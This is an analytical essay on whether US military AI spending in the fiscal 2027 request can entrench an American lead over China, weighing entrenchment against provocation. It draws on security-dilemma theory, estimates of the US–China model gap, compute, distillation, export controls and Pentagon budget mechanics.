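# Can military funding secure the American lead in artificial intelligence?

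## The claim and the objection

American defence policy aims to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, especially China, in artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of large, concentrated military spending on AI expect it to make the American lead last. Critics expect it to push China to spend in response, which would leave the lead no safer and might put both countries in more danger. Both predictions matter for the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027.

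The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, requests $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". The money would fund computing centres owned by the government, along with some that contractors would own and run. According to the overview, the department wastes money by buying processors in scattered batches, and a single planned system would build "enduring strategic advantage". Saving money through bulk buying is an ordinary reason for a purchase, but an enduring advantage is a much larger claim because it depends on what rivals do over the following years. In mid-November 2026, Congress still had no clear path to approving the money, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

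Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, an essay for the website China-US Focus, gives the objection from the Chinese side. Qi, who teaches international studies at Peking University, argues that each country tends to see the other's new deployments as pressure and then commits equal or greater resources to catching up, so that both may "win the race but lose security". On this view, the United States could extend its lead and still become less safe, and Qi does not predict that it will fall behind. Much of the disagreement arises because one side is talking about the lead while the other is talking about safety.

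### Who pays, and what the military buys

Most of the money behind American AI is private. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. A developer trains such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Training the model and using it both require processing power, known as compute. Compute comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, which operators install by the thousand in data centres.

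The Department of War (2026) accepted this division of labour in the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January. He planned to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into the sector. He gave no period for that sum, so it can be compared only loosely with the $46.0 billion request. Even $200 billion, the least the phrase allows, is more than four times the request.

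The military is therefore one large customer of a commercial industry. It pays for research and trials, such as Ender's Foundry, a project meant to speed up combat simulation. It also buys computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes officials who plan hardened data centres, cleared for secret work, and a first fleet of GPUs and supercomputers to fill them. Much of the software it buys is commercial, and the department wants to give its three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading American models through a service named GenAI.mil. It also buys autonomous weapons, which carry out part of a mission without a human operator directing each step. The 2027 request includes more money for drones and defences against drones than for computing.

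### The argument for entrenchment

Nobody in these debates sets out the case for "enduring advantage" as a formal argument, but it has to run roughly as follows.

1. The money adds capability that the United States would not otherwise have had.
2. The gain stays exclusive, at least for some years.
3. The rival is unable to match the gain, or chooses not to.

Conclusion: the spending consolidates the lead, meaning that the lead holds or grows even after rivals have had time to respond.

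The first premise is uncertain because military spending can replace private investment instead of adding to it. If the Pentagon orders GPUs that a private laboratory would otherwise have bought, the country has no more compute than before. Economists call this crowding out. If the order instead persuades a manufacturer to build a factory it would not otherwise have built, public spending has increased private investment, which is called crowding in. The premise is most plausible for things the commercial market has little reason to supply, such as data centres that can hold classified material, and less plausible for frontier models, which companies are already racing to build with their investors' money.

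American gains in AI may not stay exclusive, because a rival that cannot copy a building full of GPUs may still be able to copy the models trained there. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, accused China of "distilling" American models, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which Michael said amounts to copying the original for a fraction of the price. If he is right, rivals can obtain part of every American gain in models, whoever paid for it. Some developers also publish their models' parameters, so anyone can run or adapt these open-weight models without distilling anything.

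At the same hearing Michael came close to stating the third premise. He told the senators that staying ahead on chips, power, innovation and raising capital gives the United States a "six to 12 month lead", and added "maybe we could extend it". That "maybe" is much more modest than "enduring". His claim is also that China falls behind because it lacks the inputs. A rival that had the inputs might still hold back if its leaders preferred to spend the money at home, but an American planner has less reason to count on that.

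The argument requires all three premises to be true. A reader who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a one in three chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the same reasoning applies to the opposing argument.

### The argument from provocation

1. The rival notices the spending.
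2. It attributes the spending to hostile aims.
3. It has the means to reply.

Conclusion: the rival makes a counter-investment, which is spending that it would not have made, or not so soon, without the leader's spending.

Military spending on AI is easy to notice because the Pentagon publishes its budget requests, with a description and a dollar figure for each item. But some details are secret. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", and the Department of War classifies the specifics. A foreign analyst has to guess what the money is for, and such guesses tend to be pessimistic.

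On the second premise, a suspicious reader can find plenty of evidence in the department's public language. In the January strategy, the Department of War refers to "Military AI Dominance", an "AI arms race" and making American forces more lethal. Hegseth was addressing his own commanders to hurry them, but Chinese officials can read the memo too.

The two arguments conflict at the third premise, which covers money, engineers and chips. Whatever stops China from matching an American gain also stops it from replying in kind. Someone who believes that China cannot get enough advanced chips therefore has reason both to expect entrenchment and to doubt that provocation will do much harm. But a rival without enough chips could still respond by spending on something else that offsets the American advantage, such as more missiles or better methods of copying.

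The conclusion also requires China's reply to be additional spending, a condition that critics of the military funding often overlook. Qi himself notes that China's leaders already want basic military modernisation by 2035 and a world-class force by mid-century, with AI playing an important part. Money that Beijing would have spent on those goals anyway is not a reply to Washington.

Entrenchment and provocation can both happen at once. Take a lead of nine months, the middle of Michael's range, and suppose that new American spending would stretch it to fifteen months if China did nothing. China replies, and its reply takes back four. The lead settles at eleven months. Supporters can point to the two months gained, and critics can point to a Chinese programme that would not otherwise exist. Both would be right, and the useful question is how much of each the money bought. (These numbers, again,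 are invented.)

### The security dilemma

A rival can read hostile aims into military spending that a state regards as protective. The standard explanation in international relations is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and arm in turn. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic treatment. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such purely defensive options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that strong could also raid its neighbours' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

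Jervis reprints part of a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The officer wrote that if only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain, but it would still have avoided the worst case, so he favoured building. Jervis points out that the officer never listed the possibility that neither side would build. The officer also described Britain's advantage as "defensive" and Russia's as "offensive", though both railways would run through the same country. An official could make nearly the same argument for building data centres today.

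Jervis attributes part of the problem to a failure of empathy. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful, and assume everyone else knows it too, will take a rival's protest or rearmament as proof of aggression. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should recall the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Leaders who reason this way see no drawback to arming except the expense.

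In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis names two conditions that make the dilemma less severe: defence has the advantage over attack, and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Government data centres do poorly on the second condition, because the same GPUs can schedule truck repairs or help pick targets, and satellite photographs can't show which. Interceptors that protect American bases from drones do better. On the first condition, Qi worries that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. A government that doubts whether its weapons would survive may feel that it has to use them before they are destroyed.

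Jervis also explains that a state will arm at the first ambiguous sign from a rival if it could not survive being cheated or surprised, while a state that could survive this can wait to see what the rival is doing. This is a problem for advocates of military AI spending, because the more decisive they make an AI lead sound, the more reason they give Beijing to prevent the United States from having one.

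Two points complicate the critics' case. Qi thinks the rivalry is worse than a plain security dilemma because both sides hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their favour. If so, American restraint would reassure China less than the theory suggests, and less of China's spending would be a response to American spending, since China would be investing heavily in any case. Jervis himself also warns that a government that has learned to see security dilemmas everywhere may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as the British did when they took Hitler's grievances to be limited and legitimate. A government can learn from the theory that its arms may frighten others, but not whether a particular rival is frightened or ambitious, and the rival may well be both.

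### Three kinds of leadership

Much of the argument about "the AI lead" goes wrong because people use the phrase for three different things.

Leadership in frontier models means having the most capable models. Michael's six to twelve months refer to this kind of lead, which is the time a rival needs to match the leader's current capabilities on a stated measure.

A country leads in the economic use of AI when its firms and public services put it to profitable work sooner or more widely than those of other countries. Success depends on managers, workers and customers at least as much as on laboratories, and a country can do well with models that are some way behind the best.

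Leadership in fielded military systems means having AI that works for the units that use it. Hegseth claimed this lead in the January strategy, where he wrote of an American lead in "integrating this technology".

A country can easily lead in one of the three and trail in another. Suppose that American models are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the Pentagon needs a year to approve and install a new model while the Chinese military needs a month. Chinese units would then be using models about two months ahead of those in American units. The Department of War evidently worries about this kind of delay, since Hegseth ordered that the newest models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release.

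Official statements treat leads in fielded military systems, frontier models and the wider economy as one. Hegseth opened the strategy with Executive Order 14179, in which President Trump made "global AI dominance" the means to both prosperity and national security. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from a research institute at the National Defense University, treats the mixing of defence modernisation with economic competitiveness as deliberate. Mixing them may be good politics, but it makes the claim of enduring advantage hard to test. Government-owned data centres could plainly help with fielded systems. They would help with frontier models only if the government or a company used them to train models that rival the best commercial ones. Their effect on the wider economy is likely to be small, and could be negative if they take chips and electricity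 from private users.

The objection also applies to one kind of lead more than the others, since Qi writes about military deployments. A better commercial chatbot may worry Chinese planners, but it does not threaten their missile silos the way an AI targeting system does. So the same budget could entrench one kind of American lead while provoking China through another.

### The order of the questions

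To judge the dispute, we first need to know how large the lead is, in each of its three meanings, and how fast rivals have closed such gaps before. A lead that would disappear by itself within a year needs a different defence from one that would last a decade. We also need to know how much money Congress has approved, as opposed to what the Pentagon has requested, and how that compares with private investment. We need both the size of the lead and these spending figures to estimate what the military's share adds. The next question is how the rival is likely to respond. Theory allows several responses, so we need to check the prediction against earlier American programmes and what China has done since 2014. The last question is how to spend the money, because some purchases may add a good deal to the lead while alarming China very little.

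## Measuring the lead and how fast rivals catch up

The United States leads China in frontier models by about half a year. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months, so the lower half of Emil Michael's "six to 12 month lead" looks about right. The American lead in compute is far larger. Each country is ahead in some aspects of adoption. Neither military publishes enough for outsiders to compare the systems its units use.

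### Model capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four months to fourteen. Newer estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind at cyber tasks. The newest and highest of these estimates is from late November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls and an American crackdown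 on distillation.

People also cite a shorter figure of four months, which Epoch AI published in May 2026. It measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, rather than how far China trails the United States. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the world's best model had not been clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the reruns. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

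American companies also publish weights, which is probably one reason the open-weight lag differs from the Chinese lag. Epoch found that open models were only three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and for much of that time the best were Meta's Llama models, which are American. By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the two comparisons now involve much the same models.

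Hacking is among the AI capabilities with the most obvious military use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American ones. The Chinese models performed about as well as frontier models that were four to seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

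AISI first gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February. AISI then set the models to attack simulated company networks. One network has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to break, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a second-rank American model that was seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. Also, nobody was defending the networks, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

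The Chinese models were much cheaper to run, a difference that isn't captured by measuring the lag in months. At advertised prices, one full attempt at a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

The United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which estimates a somewhat longer lag in general ability. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, but finds that it was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. The scores below, in per cent, are from the same assessment. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview are American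 models from April 2026.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real public code | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
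| ExploitBench | Turning browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test can no longer separate the models, because all of them get nearly everything right. Their scores on PortBench are far apart. PortBench is also the only test in the table that CAISI keeps private, so no developer can have trained a model on its questions. Difficulty must explain part of the spread, since ExploitBench is public and the gap there is wide too. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, and mentions an early one, Yi, whose score fell on fresh questions.

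Epoch accepts that its estimate is probably too low, because of the private tests and because American companies sometimes hold back their best models. Other errors overstate the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the Chinese models. Volunteers also keep improving open-weight models after release, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these adapted versions often match or beat the original. On balance, the true gap is more likely to be above six months than below.

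### Why the estimates differ

A model's measured lag can vary by a factor of two depending on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, six on CAISI's overall measure and nearly seven on AISI's networks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag of only 3.4 months on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, measured from the first closed model to reach the same score. The best closed model at the time scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

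Release dates also make the lag hard to measure, because companies launch models every few months and progress shows up in jumps. Kimi K2.6, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5's release and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines, which avoids having to choose one model to count from.

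Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, led several observers to declare in July 2026 that China had caught up with the United States. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says K3 "all but erased" the American lead, and cites a web design coding test in which K3 beat the newest American models. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports a similar verdict from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. British and American government testers then assessed K3's hacking ability, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" the latest American models. K3 was nearly level with American models on some tasks and well behind on others, and Axios generalised from the tasks where it did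 well.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which tends to make it look tiny. Bloomberg Intelligence found a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. A given percentage gap in test scores does not correspond to a fixed difference in ability. On the mathematics test in the table above, even a large difference in ability could produce a gap of only one or two points.

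Ratings also have an arbitrary zero, so the percentage gap between two models is not meaningful. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports figures from Stanford University's AI Index for Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two unnamed models. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. That is a gap of 2.7 per cent, but if Arena took 1,000 points off every model, the gap would become 8 per cent and no ranking would change. The meaningful number is the difference of 39 points. Under the standard formula, it implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56. This is a slight preference, and it reflects which answers people like, not necessarily which model can do harder work.

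### What a few months are worth

If an index of model capability rises by 15 points a year, a rival four months behind trails by 5 points (15 × 4/12). Epoch measured a gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models in early 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points is a lag of a little over six months, which agrees with Epoch's stricter count and is another reason to think four months is too low an estimate.

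A lag that stays constant in months can still mean a growing gap in what models can do. Suppose the length of task a model can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A four-month lag is then a factor of two, and a seven-month lag is a factor of about 3.4 (2^(7/4)). When the leader's model can finish an eight-hour task, a rival's model four months behind can finish a four-hour one. If the pace holds for another year and the lag stays at four months, the leader's model will handle 64-hour tasks and the rival's will handle 32-hour ones, so the gap will have grown from four hours of work to 32.

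Whether this difference matters depends on the task. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Once a rival's model is good enough for a task like this, even if it isn't the best in the world, the leader's extra months give little protection.

A short lead would matter much more if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. The country with the better model would then improve faster, and its lead would grow by itself. There is no clear sign of this so far, since the Chinese lag has fluctuated since 2023 without runaway growth or decline. However, an effect that had only just begun would not be visible yet.

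### Compute

American AI compute is roughly 16 times China's, according to 80,000 Hours. Yet American models are only half a year ahead, partly because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before.

Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months if China learned nothing from American models, and that distillation would let China recover about half of that lead. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months, or perhaps half that after distillation. These figures are rough and second-hand, but if they are anywhere near right, buying a much longer lead with compute alone would be extremely expensive.

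A count of chips by country also doesn't show who controls them or what they are used for. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a data centre in South-East Asia, and those chips count towards neither country's total. Much of the American total is used to answer customers' questions, and it is divided among competing companies, so no single American project has sixteen times the computing power of a Chinese one.

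### Talent and private investment

More than half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours. China also publishes more AI research than any other country, as Jin and colleagues note. Counts by nationality or schooling can mislead, because many Chinese graduates work in American laboratories and contribute to the American lead. A change in American visa rules or Chinese salaries could prompt them to leave. Talent is therefore the least secure American advantage, and military spending on data centres does nothing to retain it.

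The United States drew $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, against China's $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to one. Heffernan, who also takes these numbers from Stanford, cautions that Chinese government funds narrow the gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Yet the American lead in models is only about half a year, so the investment ratio, which compares inputs, shouldn't be taken as a measure of the lead itself.

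Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers constantly mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. They treat a Chinese plan to lead the world by a certain year, or a large number of patents, as evidence that China is catching up, even while its models remain months behind in tests.

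### Adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that most of these comparisons measure the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and machine tools, which have uses in nearly every industry. Such a technology makes a country richer only as it spreads, which takes decades. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine-based manufacturing through American industry and the American colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use the new technology.

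If Ding is right, national power in 2050 will depend much less on a six-month lead at the frontier than on how many hospitals, factories and tax offices know how to use a good model. In an earlier article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he found that China ranked well on invention and considerably worse on spreading new technology through its economy. His data predate most business use of chatbots, so the finding may not hold for AI.

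The usual objection to Ding's argument is that his cases span decades and concern economic growth. A state can win or lose a war in a few weeks, with whatever its forces already have. An advantage in finding submarines would matter at once, even if it did nothing for productivity. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for the economic lead and weaker for frontier models and fielded systems.

Some adoption figures favour America and others favour China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a chatbot with about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week. But developers have adopted Chinese open-weight models in large numbers because they are cheap and anyone can modify them. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists use these models at similar rates. They also found almost no mention of the models in American patents, and suspect that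 company lawyers prefer to leave them out. None of these counts measures whether users get more done, since a person who asks a chatbot for recipes and a factory that reorganises its maintenance around a model each count as one user.

### Fielded military systems

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, makes an argument about armed forces that resembles Ding's about economies. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he says that whether a military adopts a major innovation depends partly on money, especially the cost of each unit and whether a civilian market shares that cost. It also depends on what he calls organisational capital, the capacity to experiment, retrain people and break up old career paths. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, but the Royal Navy long treated them as support for its battleships, while the American and Japanese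 navies learned to fight with carriers at the centre of the fleet.

AI software costs little to copy, so by Horowitz's reasoning most countries will be able to afford it. Making the organisational changes needed to use it well is harder. A commander gains very little from a good targeting model if firing still requires four signatures. In the 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expected commercial AI to spread quickly and give its first users only a short advantage, and systems with purely military uses to spread more slowly.

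No public measure shows how much AI either military has fielded. Hegseth's order to deliver new models within 30 days sets a target, but until someone reports actual delivery times, outsiders cannot tell whether it is being met. Chinese military units have published requests for software built on DeepSeek's models, but the analysts McFaul and Bresnick say in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that such requests cannot show how much of that software is in use. Any claim that either country leads in fielded systems is therefore a guess or based on secret information.

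### How an advantage leaks

China could hardly stay about half a year behind a rival with 16 times its compute without learning from that rival's discoveries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be about 13 to 14 months behind, rather than today's six or seven, if their developers could not follow the Americans. The simplest benefit of following is knowing what worked. If an American laboratory tries twenty methods to find one that saves compute, a Chinese laboratory that learns which one worked can skip the other nineteen.

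Some of this knowledge is in print. In 2017, Google researchers published the design that underlies nearly all current language models, and anyone could build on it. American companies now publish less about their best systems, but rivals can still pick up hints from blog posts, conference talks and gossip. Releasing a model's weights gives others the whole working model, but the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the United States gains as much from open weights as its rivals do.

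A developer can distill even a closed model by sending it questions over the internet and training on its answers. Good answers to hard questions are expensive to get from human experts, so taking them from a stronger model saves money and time. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. China's embassy called the charges against the company entirely unfounded.

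The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor results at hacking fit the accusation. A model trained on another model's answers learns best the topics it was asked about, and an American company that blocks dangerous requests gives the copier few good examples of an attack. This explanation is plausible, but the results are weak evidence of copying, since a developer with too little compute could also produce a model that is good at web design and bad at hacking.

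The Institute for Progress attributes about six months of Chinese laboratories' catch-up to distillation alone, but ChinaTalk attributes a similar amount to all forms of following together. If ChinaTalk is right, stopping distillation would recover only part of the six months, because the Chinese laboratories would still know which methods work.

The other ways rivals catch up are theft, hiring and access to chips. A spy who copied the parameters of a frontier model would give China all of that model's abilities the same day, but not the knowledge of how to make the next one. People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher who has spent three years at an American laboratory knows about failed experiments that nobody writes up. Smugglers bring in chips that American law forbids companies to sell to China, and Chinese developers can also rent such chips in third countries.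 The accusations against Moonshot include the use of restricted American chips in Thailand.

### What slows it down

In October 2022, the United States introduced export controls that cut China off from the most advanced chips, and it tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025, it loosened them by opening a licensing route for one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200.

DeepSeek's response to the export controls is the best-known case of adaptation. The company trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within the 2022 limits. The H800 calculates about as fast as the banned H100 but passes data to neighbouring chips at roughly half the speed, which can slow training when thousands of chips work on one model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company coped. DeepSeek's engineers wrote code that kept the chips calculating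 while data was in transit, did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, and designed the model to use only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one piece of text.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at under $6 million, and in January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. According to the company's report, the sum covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments and staff. Even so, DeepSeek had saved a great deal. In Epoch AI's table, a later version, V3.2 from December 2025, scores 146.5, while GPT-5, from four months earlier, scores 150.0. V3.2 was trained on about one-sixteenth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, though Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative. Some of the saving came from clever engineering and some from following a leader that had shown what was possible, but the scores alone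 don't show how much came from each.

Jin and colleagues looked for the same adaptation across the whole Chinese industry. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers focused more on methods that save compute. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers also began copying more open-source language-model projects to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies a week for each Chinese-linked project, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, against 0.012 a week for each American one. The effect is modest, and Chinese developers may have been turning to open models anyway. But the timing fits a reaction to the announcements, and the increase was clearest around the chip controls.

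This probably doesn't mean the controls failed. Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that this will continue for at least the next few years. The specifications of Chinese chips are improving, but the software needed to program them is unstable and poorly documented. A company that has to work around its chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, and its best model's score doesn't reflect either loss. The controls seem to have limited the scale of Chinese AI more than its quality. They have also given Chinese firms a strong reason to build their own chips, which could weaken the controls in the long run.

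The need for tacit knowledge also slows rivals. People acquire this know-how by doing a job and can't fully write it down, which makes it hard to steal through espionage. An example is the sense of when a training run is going wrong. Scale slows rivals too, because some problems appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together, and a laboratory that has never run that many hasn't had the chance to solve them.

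### Stealth fighters, models and data centres

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give the fullest argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they reject the common belief that a latecomer can avoid the cost of research by imitating or stealing. They argue that weapons have become so complex that a country needs a very advanced industry just to use stolen designs. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit and spread across large organisations, so a country cannot get it from documents or a defector.

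Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906, and Germany had an equivalent in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, but China's rival, the J-20, did not follow until 2017, after years of espionage against American aircraft programmes. Early J-20s used Russian engines because China could not yet make good enough ones. Critics can reply that China has since fitted its own engines, and that a fighter somewhat worse than the F-22 may be good enough in large numbers close to home. Even so, China took more than a decade to field its fighter, while Germany took three years to field its battleship.

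Chinese developers have matched American models within months. Gilli and Gilli's argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy applies poorly to AI models, and DeepSeek's ingenuity is only part of the reason. An air force that steals an engine's plans still has to cast the turbine blades, but a computer can copy a model's parameters perfectly in hours. Chinese engineers can also query an American model over the internet and learn from its answers, which they couldn't do with an F-22. Models also come from a civilian industry whose researchers publish, change employers and talk to each other.

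Their argument applies at least partly to making a new frontier model. That work depends on tacit knowledge, and the weak results of Chinese models on private tests are what one would expect if copying had reproduced the answers better than the underlying skill. But the need for tacit knowledge delays rivals by months in AI, whereas it delayed them by years with the fighter.

The buildings and power supply of a data centre are easy to copy, but its advanced chips are hard to copy. China puts up buildings and power stations quickly, and Heffernan counts electricity for data centres among the areas where it is gaining fastest. Advanced chips illustrate Gilli and Gilli's argument as well as fighter engines do. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on specialist suppliers that took decades to develop. China's chips still lag,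 even though it has had the motive, the money and many spies. Rental weakens this advantage, because a company that can rent American chips abroad doesn't need to copy them.

Pentagon spending on better models therefore probably buys a lead of about half a year over China. Spending on more chips buys something China cannot reproduce for several years, provided that nobody rents or smuggles the same chips to Chinese users. Fielded systems may be harder still to copy. A network that links a model to radars, radios, missiles and crews who have practised with it has the kind of complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe, and a rival that stole the model would still lack the parts that are harder to copy.

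## Counting the money

The Department of War requested more than $100 billion for AI computing, drones and defences against drones in fiscal 2027. By 5 December 2026 Congress had approved almost none of it. Most of the money depends on a special budget law that the White House budget director has nearly given up on. The published totals are also easy to misread because they combine data centres, drones, interceptors and communications networks. The department describes $2.2 billion of the money as research on AI itself.

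### How to read the request

The Department of War's budget *Overview* (2026) lists a request of $1,450 billion for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). Of this, $1,100 billion is discretionary funding, which Congress grants through yearly appropriations bills. The other $350 billion is mandatory funding, which in this request means money from a separate budget reconciliation law. The Senate can pass a reconciliation law by a simple majority, whereas the minority can block most other bills with a filibuster. Republicans used this route in 2025 to give defence about $150 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, the department sought mandatory money for several of the administration's priorities, including drones, AI and the Golden Dome missile shield.

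The department presents its request as a 44 per cent increase over fiscal 2026, but that assumes Congress will pass a reconciliation law that didn't exist when the department published the figure. Without the law, the increase would be 9 per cent (1,100 ÷ 1,009).

Turning a budget request into a working machine also takes a long time. Congress first grants budget authority, which is permission to commit the money. The department then obligates the money, mostly by signing contracts, and pays as the contractors deliver. People often call all of these amounts "spending", though years can separate them. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the department had obligated only half of the money in it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee adds that ordinary appropriations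 move faster. Such a delay matters more for AI than for most military equipment because the American lead in models is about half a year. Chinese developers could close today's gap before the department had signed its contracts.

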